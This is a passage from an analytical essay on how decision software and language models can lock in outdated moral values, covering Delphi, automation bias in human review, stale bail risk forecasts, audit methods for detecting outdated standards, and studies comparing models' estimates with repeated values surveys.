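How such a model produces its answers can make this worse. Training rewards it for giving each answer a probability close to the share of workers who chose it. Suppose 60 of 100 workers say that lenders may charge divorced people more, and 40 say that this is wrong. The model does best by assigning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which fairly summarizes the poll. But if it prints only the most likely answer, it will approve the charge every time, and its output will not show that 40 workers disagreed. If opinion later shifts until 60 object, the model will keep approving the charge until somebody retrains it. Talat and colleagues call this kind of approach "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority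 without letting anyone join a debate.

Delphi's developers reply that they set out to describe moral opinion, not to prescribe it. In *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 collecting many people's judgments and looking for common patterns. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule widely held beliefs, and the developers agree that a system like theirs needs such constraints.

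In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 38 human rights for each of 213 groups of people. It failed to affirm the right in 1.3 percent of cases, most often for groups such as the poor and the homeless. A first attempt to correct this with extra training examples, many of them about race, gender and other identities, reduced the rate to 0.7 percent. The researchers also accept that norms change over time, and say that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on how people should act.

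Talat and colleagues reject the distinction because they think any program that outputs a moral judgment is prescribing. This seems too strong for a research demonstration, since a newspaper can report a poll about abortion without taking a side. But it would be true of a bank that used such a program to set its interest rates, because a prediction about public opinion would then determine what people paid. The constraints that the developers want to add would not solve the problem of outdated values, since somebody has to choose the principles, and those may also come to look outdated.

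### Whether people do any better

Human officials can hold on to old values just as firmly. At St George's, leaving the shortlist to the selection panel would have kept the discrimination, because the program's bias came from the panel. Delacroix quotes G. K. Chesterton's complaint that even the best legal officials "have got used to it" and see only "the usual man in the usual place". Her account of habit explains how this happens. An officer who has charged 2,000 divorced people the higher rate may no longer notice that she is making a moral choice.

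People can offer a variety of judgments. Suppose a bank has 50 loan officers, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of coming to doubt the higher rate. If they think independently, the chance that at least one comes to doubt it within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A single program with fixed weights has no such chance. But officers who trained together are less independent, and a doubter also needs someone who will listen, which William Evans did not have at St George's.

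An officer's judgment is also harder to inspect than a program. Submitting one file twice would probably not work as a test, because she would remember the first version, so an auditor has to compare her decisions about different people. If she approves 80 percent of married applicants and 70 percent of equally creditworthy divorced ones, the auditor needs about 290 of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. Asking her may not help, because she may not know that divorce influenced her. She can at least try to justify her decision, which Hildebrandt distinguishes from explaining how software reached a result. Others can then argue with her reasons, if they are her real ones.

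### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

In many institutions, software makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. American courts use COMPAS, a program that scores people's risk of reoffending, in this way. Judges remain fully responsible for the outcome, but Hildebrandt warns that the "aura of objectivity" around computers may strongly influence them. She also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, and adds that when software prioritizes some types of case, it pushes others down the queue without any human decision.

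A reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software can correct very little. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them depend on an outdated value, and the reviewer overrides 20. Even if all 20 are among the 100, the other 80 go through. If she picks the 20 at random, she will catch about two. In general, if she overrides a share r of all recommendations and a share f depend on the outdated value, she can correct at most r/f of those. Her override rate may be low because the system is good and gives her little to correct. But she is especially likely to miss an outdated value, since she may share it or assume that it is official policy. A legal right to human review therefore offers little protection if reviewers are unwilling to disagree with the software.

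If the lender records the officer's approvals as human judgments and trains its next model on them, that model will reproduce the old rule, which will then appear to have her endorsement. Each round of this feedback loop would make the rule seem better supported.

The lender can test whether the loan officer is exercising judgment. It could ask her to decide a sample of files before she sees the recommendations. It could also plant some recommendations that plainly break its policy, and if she approves 45 out of 50, her signature is little evidence of judgment. These checks take time, and an officer with 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Planted errors also test mainly her attention, because somebody has to know beforehand that they are errors. They would not show whether she could recognise a flaw in the policy itself.

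### What to withhold from software

All of these critics would allow computers some role in decisions. Hildebrandt would have courts make the final decision on what a legal norm means, and would not let software developers make choices that belong to the public. She would accept automated administration if people could get a justification and appeal to an independent court. Delacroix would keep autonomous systems away from open-ended questions about how to live, but welcomes tools that keep doctors and lawyers morally alert. Talat and colleagues would let models assist people but not make moral judgments, and point out that a seat belt makes a car safer without understanding ethics.

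For loans, jobs, bail and medical priority, their position suggests a division like this:

| Decision | Question for people | Possible support tool |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | May divorce affect the price? | Forecast repayment and check the applicant's income |
| Jobs | Should "culture fit" count? | Find missing documents and compare results between groups |
| Bail | How much risk justifies detention? | Estimate the risk of a missed hearing |
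| Medical priority | Should the sickest come first? | Estimate survival with and without treatment |

People can decide a moral question together instead of leaving it to the official handling each case. A court system could debate how much risk justifies detention, apply one answer to every defendant, and reopen the question when judges began to object. The tools that support these decisions also need monitoring, because a forecast can depend on value judgments, as it does when a hospital uses past spending to measure need.

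It is harder to say which questions are unsettled. Outdated values often looked settled when people automated them, and the panel at St George's may well have seen no open moral question in its grades. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill on beliefs that almost nobody in one age could escape, though a later age finds them absurd. An institution that reserved only acknowledged disagreements for people would automate those beliefs. If it reserved every question with any moral content, it would have very little left to automate, since even a loan threshold depends on whose losses count. Delacroix's unsettling prompts might help more than a fixed list of reserved questions because they could make officials doubt something that nobody yet disputes, although whoever wrote the prompt would have to doubt it first.

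## Can outdated values be detected in a decision rule?

Whichever of the four views an institution adopts, someone has to notice that a value is out of date. Auditors, loan officers and rejected applicants may suspect it, but they can act more easily with evidence from the rule itself. The easiest tests detect changes in the cases or the facts, which matter but are not changes in values. The tests that can detect an outdated value all require input from people who hold the newer one, such as fresh judgments, a revised guideline or a fact they say should no longer count.

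### Monitoring inputs and decisions

Monitoring a system's inputs, for instance with the population stability index, detects data drift. A lender can do this every night at almost no cost, but it learns nothing from it about the standard behind its decisions.

A monitor can also track a system's decisions over time. *The Case for Temporal Transparency* (2016) proposes treating the system's inputs and outputs as a time series and searching it for changepoints, the moments when the relation between the two shifts. In records of New York's stop, question and frisk program, this method found several policy changes, some unannounced.

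When a standard changes, the lack of a changepoint in a system's decisions is a warning sign of value lock-in. Suppose a state bans lenders from considering divorce, starting on 1 March. If a lender's decisions about divorced applicants follow the same pattern in June as in January, the lender is probably still using its old rule. But public opinion seldom changes on a known date, so an unchanging pattern there could mean either that the standard has stayed the same or that it has changed and the system hasn't.

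### Bail forecasts and later outcomes

Comparing forecasts with later outcomes shows when the facts have changed, and bail is a well-documented example. Many American courts use statistical tools to estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss a hearing or commit another crime. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* (2018) that these tools make "zombie predictions", because developers built them from cases decided under older bail regimes and the forecasts leave out the effect of recent reforms. Defendants often miss hearings because they forget or cannot get off work. In an experiment in New York City, text reminders cut missed hearings by 21 percent, or by 26 percent when the message contained more information. If 40 of every 100 defendants with a certain score used to miss a hearing, the better reminders would reduce that to about 30, but a tool built on the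 old cases would still predict 40.

Colorado revised its tool in October 2012 and overhauled its bail law the following May. Koepke and Robinson set the tool's forecasts of missed hearings beside the results in two counties:

| Risk category | Forecast | Denver, 2013 | Denver, 2014 | Mesa, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 5% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | 15% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% | 16% | 13% |
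| 4 (highest) | 49% | 20% | 23% | 15% |

The forecasts for the lowest category were about right, but those for the highest were more than double the actual rate. This fits Koepke and Robinson's argument, though the reform cannot have caused every mismatch. In 2012, before the new law, the tool placed 49 percent of Denver's defendants in its top two categories, although its designers had expected 31 percent.

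An inflated forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts, which would hide the error from anyone comparing forecasts with outcomes. Koepke and Robinson imagine a single mother who needs only a phone reminder to get to court, but whose score leads the court to impose a curfew and monthly office visits. She struggles to meet these conditions and misses some of her hearings.

The gap was even wider in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In 2015 the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a tool built from nearly 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* examined court data for October 2017 to December 2018. Of the released defendants the tool had flagged as a high risk for violence, fewer than 1 percent were charged with a new violent crime. The Appeal says this was less than a tenth of the rate in the training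 documents. It gives the rate in the development data as 7 percent, which would put the county's rate below 0.7 percent. For defendants without the flag, the rate was about half of 1 percent.

The age of the data is only one possible explanation. The tool's developers used cases from other places, and their figure counts rearrests, while the county's counts charges. More than half of "high risk" defendants also stayed in jail until their cases ended, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Suppose courts release half of 1,000 flagged defendants, and prosecutors charge 1 percent of those, or five people, with a violent crime. For the whole group to match the 7 percent rate, 65 of the 500 who stayed in jail, or 13 percent, would have had to commit one if released. That seems unlikely, unless judges were very good at picking out dangerous defendants. Results also vary greatly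 by place. The corresponding rate was 3 percent in Kentucky and 14 percent in New Jersey.

Whatever its causes, the Cook County gap is evidence of outdated or misapplied facts. A judge who wants to detain more people and a campaigner who wants to detain nobody could agree that the forecast was too high, but they would still disagree about whether a 1 percent chance of violence justifies jail. Koepke and Robinson treat that question as a separate moral judgment, which officials make when they attach a recommendation to each score. Officials can revise that judgment without changing the forecasts, as New Jersey's attorney general did by lowering the standards for recommending detention.

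The law professor Sandra Mayson, whom The Appeal interviewed, proposes a principle that would move the standard the other way. She argues that if a given risk would not justify locking up someone who faces no charges, it should not justify detaining a defendant either. A court that came to accept this would have to change its cut-offs, but it could not have discovered that need by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

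Outdated values can still persist because people rely on outdated facts. An advocate told Koepke and Robinson that when he asked court officials what "high risk" meant, many did not know, and others guessed that it meant a better-than-even chance of reoffending. Some of these officials might reconsider detention if they knew the real figure.

Accurate forecasts can conceal an old value. In 2017, New York City's Criminal Justice Agency said it would build a new tool from 2009 to 2015 data. Koepke and Robinson point out that this data reflects policing practices that courts had ruled unconstitutional. If police kept stopping the same people for the same reasons, arrests would continue to match the forecasts.

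### Judging the same cases under two standards

An institution can check whether a standard has changed by having people judge a sample of cases under the guidelines from the training era and again under the current ones. Only the cases where the two sets of guidelines give different answers can show whether the system's values are outdated, because a system with old values and one with new values would decide the rest the same way.

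Suppose a lender's reviewers judge 1,000 past applications by both the old and new standards, and the two standards give different results on 120. The system's decision matches the old standard on 96 of these and the new one on 24. Overall accuracy would partly hide this pattern. If the system is right about the other 880 applications, it scores 97.6 percent under the old standard and a still respectable 90.4 percent under the new one.

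Some of the 120 differences are noise, since people who judge a case twice do not always give the same answer. To measure the noise, the lender can have a second panel judge the same applications under the old guidelines. If the two panels disagree on 40, then about 40 of the 120 differences would have arisen without any change of standard. The system should be no more likely to match one panel's errors than another's, so about 20 of the 40 should match the old judgment and 20 the new. Subtracting them leaves 76 cases in which the system follows the old standard and four in which it follows the new. The estimated number of outdated decisions falls from 96 to 76, but the estimated share of cases in which the system follows the old standard after a change rises from 80 percent to about 95 percent.

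This even split depends on fresh judgments. If the lender saved money by using the original training labels as its "old" judgments, the system might match those labels even where they were mistaken, because it had learned from them.

### How much reviewers' answers change

With individual reviewers, noise can easily obscure the result. If reviewers changed 12 percent of their answers, within the range that Keswani and colleagues found for kidney patients, repetition alone would produce 120 differences in 1,000 cases. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 people labeled 50 items for each of four language tasks and repeated the work two weeks later. They matched their own earlier labels about 74 percent of the time, both overall and for offensive language. The researchers chose items on which earlier labelers had disagreed, so an ordinary sample would probably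 give a higher figure.

Panels reduce the noise. If three reviewers each change 12 percent of their answers, and their slips are independent, their majority verdict will change only about 2 percent of the time. But reviewers tend to slip on the same hard cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people applied the same guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a safe set but disagreed on 163 in a set of moderated posts. The lender therefore needs to measure noise on the same 1,000 cases, because an easier sample would make its reviewers look too reliable.

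The direction in which reviewers change their answers helps separate noise from a change of view. If reviewers are merely erratic, about as many answers should move towards approval as away from it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, hid 80 repeated items among two reviewers' work. The reviewers kept 61 and 67 of their original labels. One reviewer changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which looks like noise.

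The other reviewer called 5.6 percent of items from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10 percent in another batch labelled on a different day. A lender that collected all its old-standard judgments one week and its new-standard judgments the next could mistake a similar difference for a change in values, so it should collect both over the same days.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that another sign of changed values, over longer periods, is that reviewers agree with one another but not with their own earlier labels. They mention #MeToo and Black Lives Matter as movements that could have this effect. However, shared mistakes can produce the same pattern. In their experiment, 14 percent of the offensive-language items showed this pattern after only two weeks, and the results did not confirm that their scheme could separate the causes of disagreement.

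Reviewers also change with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques, then repeated some of the labelling after a long period of annotation. Agreement among experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement among non-experts hardly changed. An institution that brings back its reviewers from ten years ago may therefore measure their experience as well as their values.

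Using different people in each period avoids this problem, but any two groups will differ somewhat. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared labels from several English-speaking countries, then formed random groups of labelers 100,000 times to measure how much groups differ by chance. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups. A lender with several reviewers from each period could compare periods in the same way.

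### What repeat labelling needs

Repeat labelling depends on archived guidelines, which institutions do not always keep. Guideline writers also revise their rules as they go. *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of labelled medical texts, changed its rule on whether "brain" counts as an anatomical location. It could not report a formal comparison of the labellers' habits because separate versions of each labeller's work were not kept.

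It may also be impossible to measure the noise in old labels. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) draws on 292,000 everyday moral rules, most of which were labelled by only one person. It notes that the labels date from 2019 and 2020, so norms may have changed by 2024, when the researchers tested their models. If a rule has only one label and that label now looks wrong, reviewers cannot tell whether norms have changed or the labeller made a mistake.

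Applying an old standard is hard because reviewers must set aside their own views. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of whether systems follow changed policies about images, required people to judge each image by the policy text and not by personal preference. They still made mistakes when a small clause changed the right answer. Old guidelines also leave out assumptions that people shared at the time. If a handbook from 1985 told loan officers to favor "stable" applicants, it probably did not record that everyone took this to exclude the divorced.

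Another obstacle is that relabelling old data after guidelines change is often impractical, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) observes. The paper describes an alternative in which a language model is given the policy text and applies it directly. A lender could use such a model to judge thousands of files under both handbooks in an afternoon, but the model would apply whatever sense of "stable" it had learned. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps human moderators but reduces their work. When a policy changes, a keyword and similarity search finds past cases that may be affected, and moderators check and relabel only those. This works when the change is known, but searching for a term such as "divorce" will not reveal a value that nobody has questioned yet.

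The most serious failure occurs when an institution has never revised its guidelines, because the two standards are then identical and the test detects nothing. The lender can instead ask reviewers what they now think is right, but it should ask about facts and values separately. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) makes this distinction for historical surveys. Changing answers to whether smoking causes lung cancer reflect a change in medical knowledge, not in morality. A reviewer who no longer penalises divorce may likewise think the penalty is unfair, or may have learned that divorced borrowers repay more reliably than she had thought.

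### Training the same model on successive periods

An institution that recorded the date of each past decision can compare periods even if nobody wrote down the old standard. A lender, for example, can train two models of the same type, with the same settings, one on its officers' decisions from 2000 to 2004 and the other on those from 2020 to 2024. It then runs both models on the same applications. If the results differ for 90 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of those 90 are divorced, the lender knows to investigate how divorce affected decisions, even if nobody had suspected it beforehand.

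Models can also disagree by chance. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier kidney study that Keswani co-wrote, allowed for this by training models on different subsets of decisions from an invented, fixed policy and measuring how far they agreed. The policy favored the patient with more dependents, then the one with less history of drinking, and so on. The lender could train two models on separate random samples from 2000 to 2004. If these disagree on 30 of the 1,000 applications, about 60 of the 90 disagreements between periods need another explanation. Every model should be trained on the same number of cases, since models trained on less data vary more.

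Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). For the least consistent participants, the models' errors also rose with time since training in three of four comparisons. This shows that the method can detect gradual change over days, but it does not show whether the participants' morals had changed.

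Researchers who study hate speech often test models on posts from different years. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance on posts far from the training period. *ParsHate* (2026) covers Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. A model trained on a separate collection scored above 88 out of 100 on tweets from 2020 to 2022, but in the mid-50s to mid-60s on those from 2013 to 2015. Such drops do not establish that values changed, because the wording of insults may change while people still condemn the same ones.

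Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models became worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. The researchers mention words such as "gammon", which once meant only a kind of ham and is now also a political insult. They did not try to separate changes in meaning, in topic and in what people find offensive.

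Much of this trend probably has a simpler cause, which is that hateful posts became rarer in the sample. One of the models classed every post as harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50 percent in 2017 to 29 percent in 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, so its score for detecting them falls even if it classifies each kind of post as accurately as before. For GPT-4o, the best of the 20, this effect alone would lower the score from 0.76 to about 0.64, and the actual score in 2022 was 0.60. Most of that decline is therefore data drift. A comparison on identical cases, like the lender's, avoids this problem.

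Training separate models on data from different periods can detect only changes in values that affected the labels. Models trained on different years of grades from the St George's panel would probably have agreed, and the school could have taken this as reassurance.

### Changing a single attribute

The most direct test is a larger version of Collier's at St George's. An auditor changes only the marital status in 1,000 files and counts how many decisions change in each direction. She needs permission to run the system, but no archive or labels. The test can find a penalty that impact ratios would miss when nobody has thought to compare married and divorced applicants. But she first has to suspect that marital status matters, and the test shows only whether the rule uses it, so people still have to decide whether it should.

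Tests of language models need a control, because small changes in wording can alter the models' answers. In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced a word in each with a recently coined term of the same meaning. The label should not have changed, but six of the 20 models changed it more than 10 percent of the time. If switching marital status alters 50 of a lender's 1,000 decisions, and rewording an irrelevant phrase alters 40, divorce itself may explain few of those 50 changes.

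A result of zero can also mislead. Three of the models gave every sentence the same label, so their labels never changed. The auditor should therefore also vary an input that ought to matter, such as income, and check that the decisions change.

The test can miss a penalty that works through stand-ins for divorce, such as a single income or a recent change of address. The auditor could change those entries too, but she would then also be testing whether people who have just moved should pay more, and opinion on that may not have changed. Some values are not tied to any attribute, so switching one fact about a person will not reveal that they are outdated. For example, if the public comes to care more about defendants' liberty, the cut-off becomes wrong for every defendant.

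These weaknesses are a reason to combine the tests. Training on successive periods can suggest which facts people now view differently. Changing those facts shows whether the current system still depends on them, and repeat labelling estimates how many decisions are affected. A lender can save its guidelines and dated labels with each new model for almost nothing, but if it waits for a complaint, it may be unable to reconstruct them.

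## Can outdated values be detected in a language model?

A lender that trains its own rule can save its dated files and compare periods. This usually isn't possible when the lender pays for access to a developer's language model, because it has no copy of the training text, and most of that text doesn't record decisions. The lender can still ask the model questions. Researchers have mostly asked about public opinion, because old surveys show what people thought in a given year.

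Earlier work looked for old attitudes in word associations. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) compared word embeddings from successive decades of the twentieth century. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. If "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", nursing was probably associated with women in the text. The paper found that the gender associations of occupations tracked women's share of those jobs in US census data. Each embedding came from one decade, so its date was known in advance. But a current language model learns from text of many periods, and researchers have to infer from its answers which period it most resembles.

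### Comparing a model with repeated surveys

The World Values Survey has run seven rounds since 1981 and repeats many of its questions. For each country and round, it gives the share of people who chose each answer. Researchers ask a model to estimate those shares and then look for the round closest to its estimate. Suppose 60 percent of people in a country disapproved of divorce in 2000, 45 percent in 2010 and 30 percent in 2020. If a model estimates 43 percent, its answer is closest to the 2010 result and lags the latest survey by ten years.

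*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) applied this method to 40 countries, using surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The study tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The ten survey questions included how important God is in people's lives, whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether most people can be trusted. The study combined the answers into two scores. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, participation and quality of life. The two scores place each country and each model's estimate on the same map, where the average country is 0.40 units from the center.

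Each question came with three kinds of prompt, which referred to "a population of adults", a named country, or a named country and year. The models' estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from a country's latest survey when the prompt named only that country, and 0.49 to 0.62 units away when it named no country. The models therefore distinguish fairly well between countries.

To measure the lag, Daryani and colleagues used the prompt that named a country but no year. For each estimate, they found the survey with the closest result and counted the years from that survey to the latest one. They left out four countries whose attitudes had barely moved. The table gives the results, along with two measures of change explained below.

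| Model | Average lag | Countries where the latest survey was closest | Share of real change captured (median) | Reversals reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% | 0.56 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 58% | 0.68 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 0.58 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 0.45 | 1 of 6 |

The average lag can overstate the age of a model's outlook, because a lag can't be negative. A model with current but imprecise estimates will sometimes land closest to an old survey, which raises the average, and no error in the other direction can offset this. If estimates matched surveys at random, the latest survey would be closest in about 30 percent of the countries, and the average lag would be roughly eight years. Claude's results are not far from these figures, while the median lag for Gemini and Qwen is zero.

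The errors also don't consistently run in the direction expected of outdated models. Nearly every country moved toward secular and self-expression values over the period, so an outdated model should place countries too low on both scores. Three of the four models placed them slightly too low on the secular score, but three placed them too high on self-expression, and Gemini was about right. Some of the gap on self-expression may reflect real change since the last survey, which took place in 2017 in the United States.

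### How much change the models capture

The prompts that named a year give better evidence. In the ten countries where attitudes had moved in a clear direction, the models underestimated the change between the first and last survey years. For a real change of 0.30 units, Claude's estimates would typically change by about 0.14 and Qwen's by about 0.20. In the four countries where attitudes had barely moved, the models' estimates typically moved more than real opinion did. Naming the year of the latest survey, instead of no year, made almost no difference to accuracy.

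The models usually got the direction of change right, but since most countries moved the same way, a model could do this by applying one general trend to all of them. Daryani and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the periods, so that a model's estimated change for 2005–2012 might be compared with the real change for 2012–2017. If a model's estimates follow a country's own history, shuffling should make the match worse. It did for Gemini and, barely, for Claude. For GPT-5.5, the effect was clear only in the countries with four surveys. Shuffling had no effect for Qwen, even though its estimates captured the largest share of the change.

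Reversals are a harder test, because a model can't reproduce them by continuing a trend. Attitudes reversed in six of the countries: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. A model passed if its estimates turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Only four of the 24 combinations of country and model passed. Claude's estimates for Zimbabwe turned at the right time and by almost the right angle, but covered only 19 percent of the distance. An institution that relied on one of these models to follow public opinion could easily miss a backlash.

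### One question at a time

A map based on ten questions can hide changes that cancel each other out. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *ChronoCulture* by treating each question separately. They built 10,360 pairs and tested six models on them. Each pair consists of one survey question asked in the same country in an earlier and a later year, and the pairs cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

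The distance measure reflects how many people would have to change their answers, and by how many steps, to turn one year's responses into the other's. It is 0 if the responses are identical and 1 if everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018, and the share who called it fairly or very good rose from 7 to 39 percent. The average shift was about three-quarters of a step on a scale whose ends are three steps apart, so the distance is about 0.25. A test based only on the most common answer would have missed this change, because "very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018.

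A model might do badly because it has learned little about a country. To reduce this problem, Saha and colleagues kept only the three-quarters of question-and-country combinations for each model on which its undated estimate came closest to at least one survey.

They then looked at the pairs in which opinion had shifted by more than 0.03. In 80 to 87 percent of these, depending on the model, the model's estimates for the two years were both closer to the responses from one of those years. Suppose disapproval of divorce fell from 60 to 30 percent, and a model's estimates are 40 percent for the earlier year and 35 percent for the later one. Both estimates are closer to the later figure. Each estimate was closer to its own year's responses in only 9 to 15 percent of the shifted pairs.

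The models' estimates hardly change with the date, but they are not consistently closer to past opinion. Both of a model's estimates were closer to opinion in the later year in 41 to 45 percent of the shifted pairs and closer to opinion in the earlier year in 38 to 42 percent. Even where opinion had shifted by 0.20 or more, the two estimates were identical in 10 to 33 percent of pairs. When they differed, they typically captured only 26 to 40 percent of the real shift. Where opinion had stayed about the same, the estimates still moved noticeably in about a third of pairs.

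The errors varied by subject and region. On International Social Survey Programme questions where opinion had shifted by at least 0.10, the models' estimates were close for both years in roughly 40 percent of pairs on family life but only 25 percent of those on work. On World Values Survey questions with similar shifts, the figure was 35 percent for Western countries and 16 percent for the Middle East and North Africa. When attitudes were stable, accuracy was almost the same for the two regions, at 71 and 72 percent. A developer who tested a model only on stable attitudes would miss the regional gap.

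### Evidence that models reflect recent opinion

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three waves of the World Values Survey on 75 questions and found that both models agreed most with the latest wave. They suggest that this is because the people who rate models' answers during training are alive now, and because recent opinions are easier to find online. But the comparison included only countries whose opinions the models already matched well.

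The studies disagree less than they seem to. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, every model's undated estimates were also closest to the latest survey when averaged across countries. The lag appears only when each country is matched to its own closest survey. Claude's averages were almost as close to the previous survey (0.184 units) as to the latest (0.180). Saha and colleagues found that the latest survey was the closest match to undated estimates in 46 to 48 percent of cases. They compared this with chance for only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Where three or more surveys were available, the latest was closest 36 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent expected by chance.

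The evidence that models generally lean toward recent opinion is weak, but the evidence that they understate change is much stronger. Understating change is a problem for anyone who uses a model to find out whether values have changed. A lender that asked a model how attitudes to divorce had moved since 2005 would probably get an answer that understated the change, and might wrongly conclude that its rule could stay as it was.

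### Describing an attitude and applying it

None of the three studies tested a model's decisions. A model might underestimate how many people now accept unmarried couples living together, but still screen an unmarried couple's rental application on income and references alone. It might also estimate that number correctly, but give an essay a lower grade because the student mentions her unmarried parents. Survey prompts test a model's estimates about a population, and training may have affected those estimates differently from the model's judgments about individual people.

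The survey results may not show everything a model has learned about public opinion. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may contain information about the past that a simple instruction naming a year does not bring out. A different prompt might produce better estimates.

Real decisions from before and after a change of standard would make a better test. Suppose a housing association turned away unmarried couples in 1995 but accepts them today, and has kept its files from both periods. Researchers could choose 300 files from unmarried couples who fail the old standard but meet the new one. They would remove the dates and the original decisions, update the rents and incomes, and give the files to the model with the instructions the association uses in practice. The prompt would not mention public opinion, because the aim is to see what the model does when nobody has drawn attention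 to the issue.

If the model rejected 90 of the 300 files, some of those rejections might reflect general strictness, so the researchers would submit the same files with the couples listed as married. If the model then rejected 60, being unmarried would account for about 30 extra rejections, or 10 percent of the files. They should also run each version several times, since a model's answers can vary.

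The researchers would separately ask the model what share of the public thinks a landlord may turn away unmarried couples, and compare its estimate with surveys. They could repeat both halves of the test for other attitudes, such as views on divorce, accents or mothers who work. With about 50 attitudes, they would have a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation between the model's errors about public opinion and its outdated decisions. If they found one, auditors could use inexpensive survey questions to decide which attitudes to test in real files. If they found none, the survey studies would still help people who consult models about public opinion, but would be little help in finding value lock-in in decisions.

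The association would need to use unpublished files, because a model may have learned the original decisions from published ones. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of memorisation by removing obscure names from 60 passages in old books and asking four models to fill in the blanks. None of the 240 answers was correct, so the models had probably not memorised the books. The association could run the same test with names in its files.

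### Models trained on text up to a fixed date

Ten percent of files is hard to interpret without knowing how a model with outdated values would have decided the same files. Several groups have trained models from scratch only on text from before a fixed date, and these could serve as comparisons. ProgressGym's historical models are less suitable because they began as modern models.

Several language models have been trained on historical text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model trained on pre-modern Chinese texts and warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a similar model trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a set of models with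 cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Talkie-1930, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model with a historical cut-off is difficult. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and catalog notes, which Luo and colleagues tried to remove. They report that Talkie-1930 could correctly name the US president in 1936. They tested several such models by measuring the probability each assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models with historical cut-offs generally assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of later events, while a modern model's results varied little with the date of the event. This suggests that the cut-offs mostly work, although a test based on events could miss modern attitudes that got in by other routes.

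One such route is the later training that teaches a model to answer questions, because developers often use modern models to write or judge the examples. Luo and colleagues limited this by building their sample answers from words in historical documents. A housing association screening tenants would need a model with this later training, since one that can only continue a text may not reliably follow instructions.

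Even a model trained only on text from before a given date doesn't necessarily answer like a typical person of that time. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing overrepresents the elite. *Time Machine Experiments*, which asked Talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5 for moral verdicts on situations adapted from old polls, warns that such answers do not establish what people believed at the time. One situation concerned a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. If the two models disagree about this case, their different cut-offs may not be the only reason, because GPT-5.5 is also far more capable.

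An auditor might instead ask a modern model to decide as a landlord in 1930 would have. Underwood and colleagues compared the two approaches on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie-1930 did best when they measured the probability each model assigned to authentic answers. But when the models had to write their own passages to fit a particular period and social setting, the version of Talkie-1930 trained to follow instructions scored 33 out of 100, while GPT-5.6 scored 72. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored only 26, so modern models are improving quickly at this task.

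However, their imitations still tend to exaggerate how the past differs from the present. They may, for example, make female characters too pious. An imitation landlord might therefore be harsher than a real one was, which would make the association's own model look more up to date than it is.

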